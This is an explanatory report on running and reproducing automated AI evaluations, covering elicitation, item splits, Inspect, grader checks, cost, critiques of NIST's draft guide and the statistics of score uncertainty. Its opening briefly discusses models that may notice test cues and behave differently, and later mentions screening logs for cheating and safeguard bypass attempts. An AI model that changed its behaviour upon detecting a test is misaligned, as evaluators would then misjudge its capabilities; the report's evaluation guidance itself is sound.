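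A third laboratory that built a more realistic sandbox could get a different result and, in a simple comparison, appear to be the one in error. Repeating the test with identical materials can't settle who is right. The laboratories would have to vary the cues deliberately, for instance by running the same task with tidy and untidy files, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A more realistic sandbox might also change the difficulty of the task, so they would need to check that separately. According to the Network, measuring awareness that a model does not put into words is still an open research problem.

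Two laboratories may also agree because they share a bug, such as scoring code that rejects a correct address because of a full stop. The ISO model includes such an error in the general mean, *m*, so it does not show up in *s*_r or *s*_R. ISO calls it the bias of the measurement method. The 1994 edition illustrates it with a chemical test that never extracts all the sulfur from a compound, so every laboratory reports too little.

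Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that could penalise an agent for a correct solution. When they used only tasks with grading they had verified, almost all agents scored better on measures of how well they predict their own success.

Shared software such as Inspect removes accidental differences between laboratories, which makes *s*_L smaller, but it also spreads any mistake it contains to all of them. Laboratories could use the shared code for most runs and have one laboratory rebuild part of the test independently. Different results would then suggest an error in one of the two versions, and the laboratories would need to check the logs to find out which.

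### Reproducibility and validity

A chemistry laboratory can detect a method's bias by testing a reference sample with a known sulfur content. There is no equivalent for "ability to investigate a break-in", because nobody can produce a model with a known amount of that ability. Standards Malaysia acknowledges that in many technical situations the method defines what is being measured, and the idea of an independent true value does not apply. An AI test of this kind can be perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. If every break-in item had the intruder's address at the top of the log file, a model that always copied the first address could get the addresses right in every laboratory without being able to investigate a break-in.

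Retesting with new items offers only limited protection against this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that sharing a model grader predicted similar results more strongly than being designed to measure the same concept. The finding held with either of two default grader models. Two tests of the same ability may therefore agree because of how their graders judge answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence if the laboratories use different graders as well as different items. To show that the score relates to real break-ins, the laboratories would also have to compare it with evidence from outside the test, such as the model's performance on records of an actual intrusion that human experts have already investigated.

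## How an automated evaluation is designed and run

NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have each written a voluntary guide for people who run automated tests. NIST released *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by the start of December. The Network built on the draft in its own guide, which it published in July. NIST wrote for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI and outside testing bodies. The Network wrote only for outside testers and assumed that they would run existing tests, so its guide does not explain how to write new ones.

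### Deciding what to measure

Testers should start by writing down the purpose of the test, because every later decision depends on it. An institute might want to compare several models, or to judge whether one model could help criminals break into computers. Next, testers define the ability they want to measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Skill at cybersecurity" is too vague, but "finding the source of a password-guessing attack in a week of login records" is narrow enough to test. It also makes clear that the score does not measure other skills, such as analysing malicious software.

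If an ability has several parts, testers should measure them separately. In the earlier break-in test, a model has to find the intruder's address and explain the evidence. Scoring each part separately would show when a model can do only one of them, which a single score of 1 or 0 for each attempt would hide.

Testers then look for a test that fits. They should read some of the items, which would expose a flaw such as an address that always appears at the top of the log file. They should also check the difficulty. If all the leading models score close to 100%, the test is "saturated" and can no longer separate them. A human baseline helps testers interpret scores, since 10% may be impressive on a test where experts score 12%.

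Test items may also have leaked into a model's training data. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends canary strings, unique sequences of characters that test authors put into their files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the file. But a model may have seen the questions even if it can't reproduce the string, because someone may have copied them to another website without it.

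The next step is to design the protocol. According to Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft, NIST gives four principles for this: comparability between models, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These principles often conflict. For example, a test of a customer-service model has more external validity if its prompts resemble the untidy messages customers write, but the model's replies may then be harder to score.

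The Network considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before the testers get access to the model. *PREP-Eval* offers a step-by-step procedure for this, and *PREP-Eval v1.0* also covers how to report the results. Preregistration matters because testers have many defensible choices, and a tester who chose the method after seeing the results could pick the one that suited their argument. In the worked example in the first section, the same 20 attempts gave a score of 45%, 50% or 75%, depending on how the testers combined them.

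### Elicitation and the three-way split

A model may do badly on a test because the tester used a poor prompt or gave it the wrong tools. Elicitation means adjusting the prompt and tools until the test shows what the model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. An institute that skipped elicitation could therefore greatly underestimate a dangerous model's capabilities.

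However, each adjustment also gives the tester an opportunity to fit the protocol to particular questions. The Network therefore advises dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- The exploratory set has only two to five items. Testers use it to try things out by hand and read what the model produces.
- The tuning set has 70 to 80% of the items. Testers use it to compare prompts, tools and settings.
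- The evaluation set has the remaining 20 to 30%. Testers don't look at it until they have fixed the protocol, and the published score comes from these items alone.

Suppose a test has 100 items, which the institute divides into groups of 4, 72 and 24. It tries ten prompts, and with each of them the model has a 50% chance of solving any item. The prompts' scores will still differ by luck, and the institute will choose the prompt with the highest score.

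| Items on which the institute chooses the prompt | Items on which it reports the score | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | The same 24 | 66% |
| 72 | The same 72 | 59% |
| 72 | 24 others | 50% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten prompts inflates the score even if all ten are equally good. With one attempt per item and a 50% chance of success on each, a score on *n* items has a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*), which is 10.2 percentage points for 24 items and 5.9 for 72. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the winning prompt gains about 16 points on the small set and 9 on the larger one. In a real test some prompts are better than others, so the gain is partly genuine, but an institute cannot tell how much from the score on the items it used to tune the prompt.

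Splitting the items also makes the final score less precise. In the example, the held-out score rests on only 24 items and could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the number of tuning items matters more than their share. With 5,000 items, an institute could tune on a few hundred and report on the rest. Fifty items are too few to split well, so it may be better to tune on a similar test and keep all 50 for the final score.

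A laboratory should publish which items it used to tune its prompt and which it used to report results, because a second laboratory that splits the items itself will report on different ones. Variants of the same scenario should go in the same set. If they are divided between the two sets, the laboratory has partly tuned its prompt to the items on which it reports.

The evaluation set stops being independent if testers use its failures to improve the prompt. But they can't ignore every failure, since some come from faults in the test. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A sandbox crash is spurious, so testers may repair the sandbox and run the item again. Giving up too early despite having working tools is a real failure. Testers should already have tried to correct it on the development items,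 which correspond to the Network's tuning set, and any such failures that remain in the final run count against the model. Some cases fall in between, and METR lets testers treat them either way. Two careful laboratories could therefore classify the same failure differently, which is another reason to write down the rule for classifying failures in advance.

### The same settings or the best settings

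A comparison of two models can use identical settings for both or the best settings for each. For example, model A might score 60% and model B 48% with the same prompt and scaffold, but A might score 62% and B 65% when the settings are tuned for each model. Both comparisons are correct. A company that has already built its software around that scaffold should prefer A, while an institute that wants to know what a skilled attacker could do with B needs the 65% score.

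The Network resolves part of this conflict by treating scoring separately. Testers should use the same rubric and grader for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the judging. How strictly they standardise the prompts and settings should depend on their objective. If they have the resources, they can report both comparisons to show how much of B's score depends on special preparation.

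Testers who want to measure each model's best performance must decide how much effort to put into eliciting it. If staff spend two weeks on one model and two days on another, the scores reflect that difference in effort as well as the models' abilities. Testers could allow the same number of working hours or prompt variants for each model. The Network asks them at least to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. UK AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, which gives testers a practical limit. A lone criminal, for example, may lack the computing power to run many copies of the model at once. Someone may always find a better prompt, so a score obtained this way is a lower bound on what the model can do.

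The limit on an agent's tokens or spending also affects which models do well. In an example that dcod.ch gives from the draft, an agent may use 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Even an equal token limit favours models that reason briefly over models that reason at length, while a limit in dollars would favour cheap models. Either is acceptable if the report states it.

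A laboratory that wants to reproduce a score obtained with the best settings should first use the original laboratory's final settings. If it starts with its own elicitation and gets a higher score, it will not know whether the first result was faulty or came from a worse prompt.

### Writing the code and running the test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops the evaluation framework Inspect with Meridian Labs and released it in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, the framework includes more than 200 ready-made tests and can query models from over 20 providers. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect.

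An Inspect test, called a task in the software, has three main parts. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the correct answer or guidance for grading). The solver produces the answer, and may be a single call to the model or a complete agent that uses tools over many rounds. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Tests of agents also specify a sandbox in which the agent's commands run, and limits on messages, tokens, time or cost. Inspect writes a log of each run, which testers can read round by round in a viewer.

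For the break-in test, the dataset would hold the instructions, the login records and the address 203.0.113.7. The solver would be Inspect's standard agent with command-line access. A tester can replace one part and leave the others alone, for example to measure how much a new scaffold changes the score. Small options can affect the meaning of a result. One example in the documentation lets the agent submit up to three answers, so its score is closer to pass@3 than to the success rate of a single answer.

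Singapore's Moonshot framework also comes with public benchmarks and lets testers build a test from interchangeable parts. If one laboratory uses Inspect and another uses Moonshot, they need to check that both versions of a test have the same prompts and scoring rules. The previous section called this kind of comparison rebuilding.

The Network advises testers to number the versions of their code. They would move from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 after redesigning the test, to 1.1.0 after adding or adjusting something, and to 1.0.1 after fixing a bug. Even a bug fix can change scores. If version 1.0.1 accepts an address followed by a full stop and version 1.0.0 did not, results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

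The testers should then run a few items before paying for a full run, to check whether the logs are complete, the scorer works and the results are roughly as expected. Testers alternate between small runs to find bugs and larger ones to check the fixes, and they label each log with its purpose so that trial runs do not end up in the final results.

An average score can hide faults, so testers should read some of the logs, especially those of failed attempts. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or refused to do the task. A formatting error or refusal would make a capable model look incapable. In a large test, a program can search for typical refusal phrases, and a language model can look for less obvious problems, including cheating. The Network wants testers to compare this language model's output with human judgements, as they would a grader's.

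NIST's draft also covers analysis and reporting, including the uncertainty of scores. Princeton University researchers note that it calls for "qualified" claims. In the break-in example, a qualified claim might be that the model found the source of password-guessing attacks in 45% of attempts with a given scaffold and budget. A claim that the model can investigate 45% of break-ins would go well beyond the evidence.

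### The record that a second laboratory needs

A second laboratory can rerun a test only if the first laboratory kept a full record of it. The table lists the information that the Network asks for and the problems that missing information would cause.

| Record | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | The laboratories may test different models under the same name |
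| Code commit, an identifier for the exact state of the code | They may apply different scoring rules |
| Items in each of the three sets | They may report scores on different items |
| Full prompts and templates | A difference in wording may look like a difference in ability |
| Inference settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | One laboratory may let the model reason for longer |
| Tools, scaffold and budget | Attempts may end early in one laboratory |
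| Safeguards on or off, and any attempts to bypass them | Refusals may look like inability |
| Grader model, rubric and method of combining trials | The same answers may get different scores |
| Full logs of the model and the grader | Nobody can rescore the answers or find where two runs diverged |
| Settings that the testers tried and discarded | Nobody can judge how hard they searched for a good score |

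For government tests, developers sometimes give institutes a version of the model without safeguards. A score from that version shows what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed the safeguards. Evaluators should compare it with a score from the public version only to measure the safeguards' effect.

NIST's draft suggests that testers consider publishing results for each item and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University researchers want the draft to go further. They used a language model to check transcripts of customer-service agents against a set of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not reveal. An institute that tests for knowledge of weapons has reasons not to publish its transcripts, but it can keep them for another laboratory with the necessary clearance.

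### When a program can score the answers

A program can score the answers if the testers can specify a correct one in advance, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a secret string hidden in a hacking exercise, or software that passes a set of checks. Automated scoring is cheap, and the program gives the same answer the same score every time.

A scoring program can still make mistakes. One of the scorers in UK AISI's framework passes any answer that contains the target. In the break-in test, this would solve the problem of the full stop, but the scorer would also accept 203.0.113.71, a wrong address that begins with the right one, and a model could pass by listing every address in the records. A more careful program would extract a single address from a marked line, but it would fail a correct answer if the model forgot to mark the line. The institute's own example for mathematics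 questions has the same weakness.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties, but UK AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* argues that open-ended questions, which usually need a model grader, give a much more complete picture of what a model can do.

Testers using Inspect should choose the grader explicitly. By default, Inspect's built-in scorer for factual answers uses the tested model to grade itself. A laboratory that compared two models without changing this setting would use a different grader for each, contrary to the Network's advice that scoring should always be the same.

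### Checking a model grader against people

When testers compare a grader with human judgements, as the Network recommends, the percentage of agreement alone can be misleading. Suppose that experts and a grader both score the same 100 explanations from the break-in test:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Experts fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

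The grader agrees with the experts on 86 of the 100 explanations, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The experts passed 80% of the explanations and the grader passed 90%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

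The grader's error rates are even more useful. This grader passes 97.5% of good explanations and 60% of bad ones, so the model in the example scores 90% although only 80% of its explanations are good. If the error rates are the same for a weaker model with 30% good explanations, that model scores 0.3 × 97.5% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 71%. The grader therefore shrinks the gap between the models from 50 points to about 19. A sample for checking a grader should include enough bad answers, and answers from every model in the comparison, because the grader may be more lenient towards one of them.

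Testers can also use the human judgements to correct the score. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from its average score on all the outputs. If the grader passed 88% of 5,000 explanations and the sample above is a random subset of them, the corrected score would be 88 − 10 = 78%. With only 100 human judgements, the correction has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and having the grader score more explanations would not reduce it.

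Human experts also disagree, and if two of them agree on only 85% of explanations, testers should not expect a grader to do much better. The disagreement may mean that the rubric is too vague. Testers can improve the rubric by looking at early outputs, but they should finish before they score the evaluation set. Otherwise they may fit the rubric, perhaps without noticing, to one model's answers.

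A provider can also withdraw the model used as a grader. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses according to race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) identifies withdrawal of the grader as a significant operational risk, because it would break the whole test. An institute can protect itself by using a grader whose files it holds. If it can't, it should at least keep a set of answers with human scores, so that it can measure how a replacement differs.

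### What a test costs and how to make it cheaper

A test with 200 items and five trials of each requires 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes eight rounds, the institute pays for 8,000 calls to the model, plus at least 1,000 to the grader if a model scores the answers. Long tasks are disproportionately expensive because a scaffold typically sends the whole transcript back to the model in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 72,000 tokens in an attempt of eight rounds and 272,000, almost four times as many, in one of 16. However, many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

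Testers can reduce the cost of an evaluation without changing what it measures. UK AISI's framework can store model replies for reuse and send requests in batches, which providers often discount. Small trial runs help testers find a broken scorer before paying for a full run. If they find a scoring error afterwards, they can rescore the logs without running the test again.

Other savings make the result less precise or change its meaning. Running a random quarter of the items cuts the cost by about 75% but doubles the standard deviation from the choice of items. Testers could instead drop the items that every model solves or every model fails, since these do not help to rank models. This preserves more information, but the score is no longer comparable with one on the full test, and a future model might solve an item that had looked impossible. Lower reasoning effort is also cheaper, but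 it is a poor choice for testing the best a model can do, because higher effort generally improves performance, particularly in advanced mathematics.

The Network says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which steps a tester with little money should prioritize. Implementing Section 401 of the House draft, with its tests of high, medium and low computational intensity, would require an answer to the first question. Before a cheap version is accepted as good practice, it would be reasonable to require that somebody run it and the expensive version on several models and publish how far the results differ. Until then, a cheap version is best used only to pick out models that warrant the full test.

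### Objections to the guides

The break-in test illustrates the objection that automation favours what is easy to score. Without the explanation, the test would be much simpler because a program could do all the scoring, but a model that guessed the address would also get credit. The Network replies that testers should justify any decision to automate scoring, and should combine automated tests with periodic human review. NFHA's experience supports the second recommendation. When its staff checked the raw data of their housing test by hand, they found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. But human review takes time, and testers who chose automation to save money are the most likely to skip it.

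Princeton University researchers object that NIST's draft presents repeated trials mainly as a way to increase certainty, whereas they consider consistency important in itself. An agent that has a 70% chance of success on every task will complete a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If another agent always succeeded on the same 70% of tasks and always failed the others, a company could safely give it the tasks it can do. The researchers run each task five times, and they also want testers to reword the instructions, simulate technical faults and ask agents how confident they are. They found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

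The paper calls its findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks. Its proposal would also be expensive, since five runs under each of four conditions mean 20 attempts at each item. Whether the expense is justified depends on the objective. An agency that wants to let an agent pay benefits without supervision needs to know how often and how badly the agent fails. Consistency is less important to an institute testing whether a model can design a cyberattack, because an attacker may need only one success.

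A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations, including NFHA, says the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They say a technically perfect test can miss the most serious harms if its objective doesn't include them. They want tests of AI systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment to check both for different treatment of people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, and for worse outcomes for a protected group. They also ask NIST to support new benchmarks for these areas, because existing ones were not designed to find such problems.

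Automation is well suited to the first kind of test. A program can send a model the same request for a house many times, change only the stated race of the buyer, and compare the prices and locations of the houses it recommends, so the omission was not technically necessary. NIST could reply that a general guide cannot cover every field. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), leaves more room for particular uses by describing a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments. But the method starts from each organisation's objectives, so a lender that did not want to examine discrimination would not have to. Both documents are voluntary, so making assessments mandatory, as the coalition demands, would require a law or a regulator.

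The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety standards for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event, with no advice on how often to repeat it or what should trigger a repeat. Insurers and certifiers may rely on a score long after the developer has updated the model. Version numbers and logs make it possible to repeat a test later, but a laboratory still needs a rule for when to do so. A new model version would be an obvious trigger. Changes to a provider's serving software are harder to handle because the provider may not announce them. A laboratory could detect unannounced changes only by rerunning a small fixed set of items at regular intervals.

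## How to calculate the uncertainty of a score

Chance affects a test score in two ways. A model may answer the same item differently on each attempt, and the testers may happen to choose items that are easier or harder than usual. Whether the choice of items counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model performs on the particular items in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would perform on all potential items similar to those.

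A laboratory that reruns another's test on the same items is checking benchmark accuracy. An institute that wants to know how well a model investigates break-ins in general needs generalised accuracy, and its error range must allow for the items it could have used but didn't. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. Most AI tests differ because testers care about the model's underlying ability.

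### One set of logs, three standard errors

The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores testers would get if they repeated the whole procedure many times. Suppose the break-in test has grown to *n* = 200 items and a model attempts each one *k* = 5 times. If the model succeeds in 600 of the 1,000 trials, its average score, *p*, is 60%.

If the model solves item *i* with probability *p*_i, the variance of a single trial on that item is *p*_i(1 − *p*_i). This is zero for an item the model always solves and reaches its maximum, 0.25, for one it solves half the time. Suppose this variance averages *σ*_W² = 0.08 over all items; this is the variance within items. Because some items are harder than others, the probabilities *p*_i also vary, and we suppose their variance, called the variance between items, is *σ*_B² = 0.16. The two add up to 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4, which is the variance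 of one trial on an item picked at random.

| What the tester calculates | Formula | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for these 200 items | √(*σ*_W² / *nk*) = √(0.08 / 1,000) | 0.9 points | 58.2–61.8% |
| Error for all items of the kind | √((*σ*_B² + *σ*_W²/*k*) / *n*) = √(0.176 / 200) | 3.0 points | 54.2–65.8% |
| All trials treated as independent | √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *nk*) = √(0.24 / 1,000) | 1.5 points | 57.0–63.0% |

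The last calculation, which needs only the score and the number of trials, is wrong for both purposes. It overstates the uncertainty for the fixed items because it includes differences in difficulty that stay the same every time someone reruns the test. For the wider class, it gives too small an uncertainty because it counts five attempts at one item as attempts at five different items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against this pooling for the same reason. The figure of 1.5 points would be correct for generalised accuracy if the model had made one attempt at each of 1,000 different items.

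Testers can get both variances from their logs. They first calculate the success rate on each item. In the example, the variance of these 200 rates is 0.176. Dividing it by 200 and taking the square root gives the 3.0 points directly. For the variance within items, they take each success rate *r*, calculate *r*(1 − *r*) × *k*/(*k* − 1), and average the results. An item with three successes in five trials contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30. With only one trial per item, they cannot separate the two variances.

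Extra trials reduce the error for the fixed items much more than the error for the wider class. With 20 trials per item instead of 5, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.4 points, but the second falls only from 3.0 to 2.9, and even unlimited trials would leave it at 2.8. Running 800 items five times each takes the same 4,000 runs as 200 items 20 times each, and cuts the error for the wider class to 1.5 points. Miller therefore advises repeating each item only until *σ*_W²/*k* is much smaller than *σ*_B². In the example, five trials already bring it down to a tenth of *σ*_B². *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes finding the right number of trials for tests in Inspect by running 100 randomly chosen items ten times each and comparing the two variances.

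Setting the temperature to zero can remove the variation within items, but it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model is always right on the items where its chance was above a half and always wrong on the others. This triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

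The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about the same text, and a model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong. In Miller's example, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for these groups raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 200 break-in items were five variants each of 40 scenarios, and the success rates within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the error for the wider class would be 5.1 points instead of 3.0. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of items instead of single items.

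### The generalised linear mixed model

These calculations use one AI model's results at a time. A generalised linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is common in other fields, analyses the results of several AI models together and estimates how hard each item is. In its simplest form, the chance *p*_ij that AI model *j* solves item *i* follows

log(*p*_ij / (1 − *p*_ij)) = *θ*_j + *b*_i

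The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 for a 50% chance, positive for a higher chance and negative for a lower one. The model effect, *θ*_j, is higher for more capable AI models, and the item effect, *b*_i, is higher for easier items. The item effect is called a random effect because the method treats the items as a random sample from a larger population, in which the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that the software estimates.

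Log-odds are useful because success rates cannot go above 100%. In the table below, the second AI model's effect is one unit higher than the first's, which raises its success rate much more on the hard item than on the easy one.

| Item | Item effect | AI model with effect 1 | AI model with effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −2 | 27% | 50% |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Easy | +2 | 95% | 98% |

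To estimate generalised accuracy, the software averages an AI model's chance of success over the whole distribution of item effects, including difficulties that no item in the test happens to have. The simple form rests on several assumptions:

- The item effects are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- Once the item and the AI model are given, one trial has no influence on another.
- An item that is harder for one AI model is harder for all of them.

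Testers can relax the last assumption by adding more terms. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by UK AISI staff, describes a similar Bayesian approach that uses models with several levels, in which trials belong to items, items to subjects such as biology, and subjects to broader domains. In these models, a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another, which makes the estimates more stable when data are scarce. The institute's *HiBayES* software works directly on logs from Inspect.

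### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the mixed model on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models. They used three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions; BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. NIST's online summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compares the error ranges for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracies but different degrees of uncertainty.

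The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. For benchmark accuracy, it gave ranges that were much too wide. It is valid for generalised accuracy, but averaging several trials per item gave narrower ranges, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. NIST also points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For example, a developer might be right that its model beats a competitor's on GPQA-Diamond but have too little evidence that it is better at similar science questions.

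The mixed model also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, since questions marked "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty for the models. Either different questions are difficult for people and for language models, or the labels were inaccurate. Testers who select items by such labels, for example to make a shorter version of a test, may not get the range of difficulty they expect.

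Splitting the variance can reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. The models tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models answered more consistently when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from question to question. A laboratory that wants a more precise score should therefore favour adding questions on the penguin task, while repeated trials would help more on the logic task.

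The mixed model's narrower ranges depend on additional assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified". These assumptions can be partly checked against the data, and NIST says such checks can expose faults in a benchmark. All three benchmarks in the study consist of questions and answers, so the study does not show how much precision the method would add in tests of agents.

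### Deciding whether two laboratories agree

Suppose a second laboratory runs the same 200 items, also with five trials each, and gets 56% instead of 60%. Both laboratories used the same items, so neither had an easier set. Their scores are therefore not independent, and adding their variances is a mistake. Doing so with the two standard errors of 3.0 points for the wider class would give the difference a standard error of √(3.0² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points, and make the 4-point gap look unremarkable. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which compares models before and after compression or similar changes, likens reusing the same items to testing the same patients before and after a treatment.

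The laboratories should instead subtract one success rate from the other on each item and calculate the standard error from these differences:

SE = √(variance of the differences / *n*)

If each item is equally hard in both laboratories, only the chance variation between trials remains. The variance of the differences is then 2 × 0.08/5 = 0.032, and the standard error is √(0.032/200), or 1.3 points. The 4-point gap is more than three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

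The same method helps to compare two AI models. Wang calculates how far apart the scores of two typical models must be for the difference to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference must be 11 points if only total scores are compared, 8 if the models are compared problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 if many answers to each problem are also averaged.

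Laboratories can compare results item by item only if they exchange their results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should routinely publish such data. Institutes with secret items could exchange the number of successes for each numbered item without revealing the questions to anyone who has not already seen them.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that two laboratories agree. They may simply have collected too little data to detect a disagreement. To show agreement, they need an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as some margin. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, works as follows:

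1. Before seeing the results, the laboratories choose the largest difference that they would regard as unimportant, for example 5 points.
2. They calculate the difference and its 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either way. (The level is 90% because there are two tests, each with a 5% risk of error.)
3. They conclude that they agree if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

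The table applies this to four possible outcomes, with the same variance within items as before.

| Items and trials of each | Difference | 90% interval | Usual test for a difference | Equivalence test, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 5 | 1 point | −1.1 to 3.1 | Not significant | Agreement |
| 20 × 5 | 1 point | −5.6 to 7.6 | Not significant | Undecided |
| 200 × 10 | 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | Significant | Agreement |
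| 200 × 5 | 8 points | 5.9 to 10.1 | Significant | Disagreement |

With 20 items, the laboratories would find no significant difference and might announce they had reproduced the result, even though their data would be compatible with a true gap of 7 points. With 200 items and ten trials, they would detect a real difference that is too small to matter.

The outcome depends heavily on the margin, so a laboratory needs to justify its choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points out of 100, which is smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. For a government test, the margin should be smaller than any difference that would change a decision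 about the model. For example, if an institute would advise stronger safeguards at 65%, agreement to within 5 points is of little use for a model that scores 62%.

Choosing an equivalence margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose, because some margin will always be wide enough. In one replication with 33 observations, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found a non-significant difference of −0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.33, and called the result inconclusive rather than equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues suggest a different rule for Bayesian analyses, inferring equivalence if two intervals overlap fully. When data are scarce, this is riskier than using a margin chosen in advance, since wide intervals can overlap even if the underlying values are far apart.

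### How many items are enough

A power calculation estimates, before a test, how much data the laboratories need. Miller gives a formula for comparing two AI models on the same items, which also works for two laboratories. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of items should be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

where *V* is the variance of the differences between items, 0.032 in the example. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.032/0.03², or about 279 items. With 200 items, the smallest difference that the laboratories could reliably detect is about 3.5 points.

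Showing that the laboratories agree takes slightly more data than detecting a difference. If the true difference is zero, replacing 1.96 + 0.84 with 1.645 + 1.28 gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. This is about 305 items for a margin of 3 points and 110 for a margin of 5 points. If the laboratories differ slightly, they need more items.

These numbers are low because the laboratories are testing the same AI model. Different items are hard for different models, which makes *V* larger when two models are compared. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points between two models takes 969 items even without any variation between trials. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, raising the number of trials from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *V* could also be larger if two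 laboratories use different scaffolds and each scaffold suits different items. Adding a variance of 0.02 for this to the laboratory example would raise the number of items needed for a margin of 3 points from 305 to 495.

### Where the calculations fail

The standard formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked how well this works for small tests by simulating results with known true scores. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time, but it did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Miller recommends the standard formulas for tests with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than the later title suggests. The error at 100 items is tolerable for many purposes,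 but another method would be safer for the 24 held-out items in the previous section.

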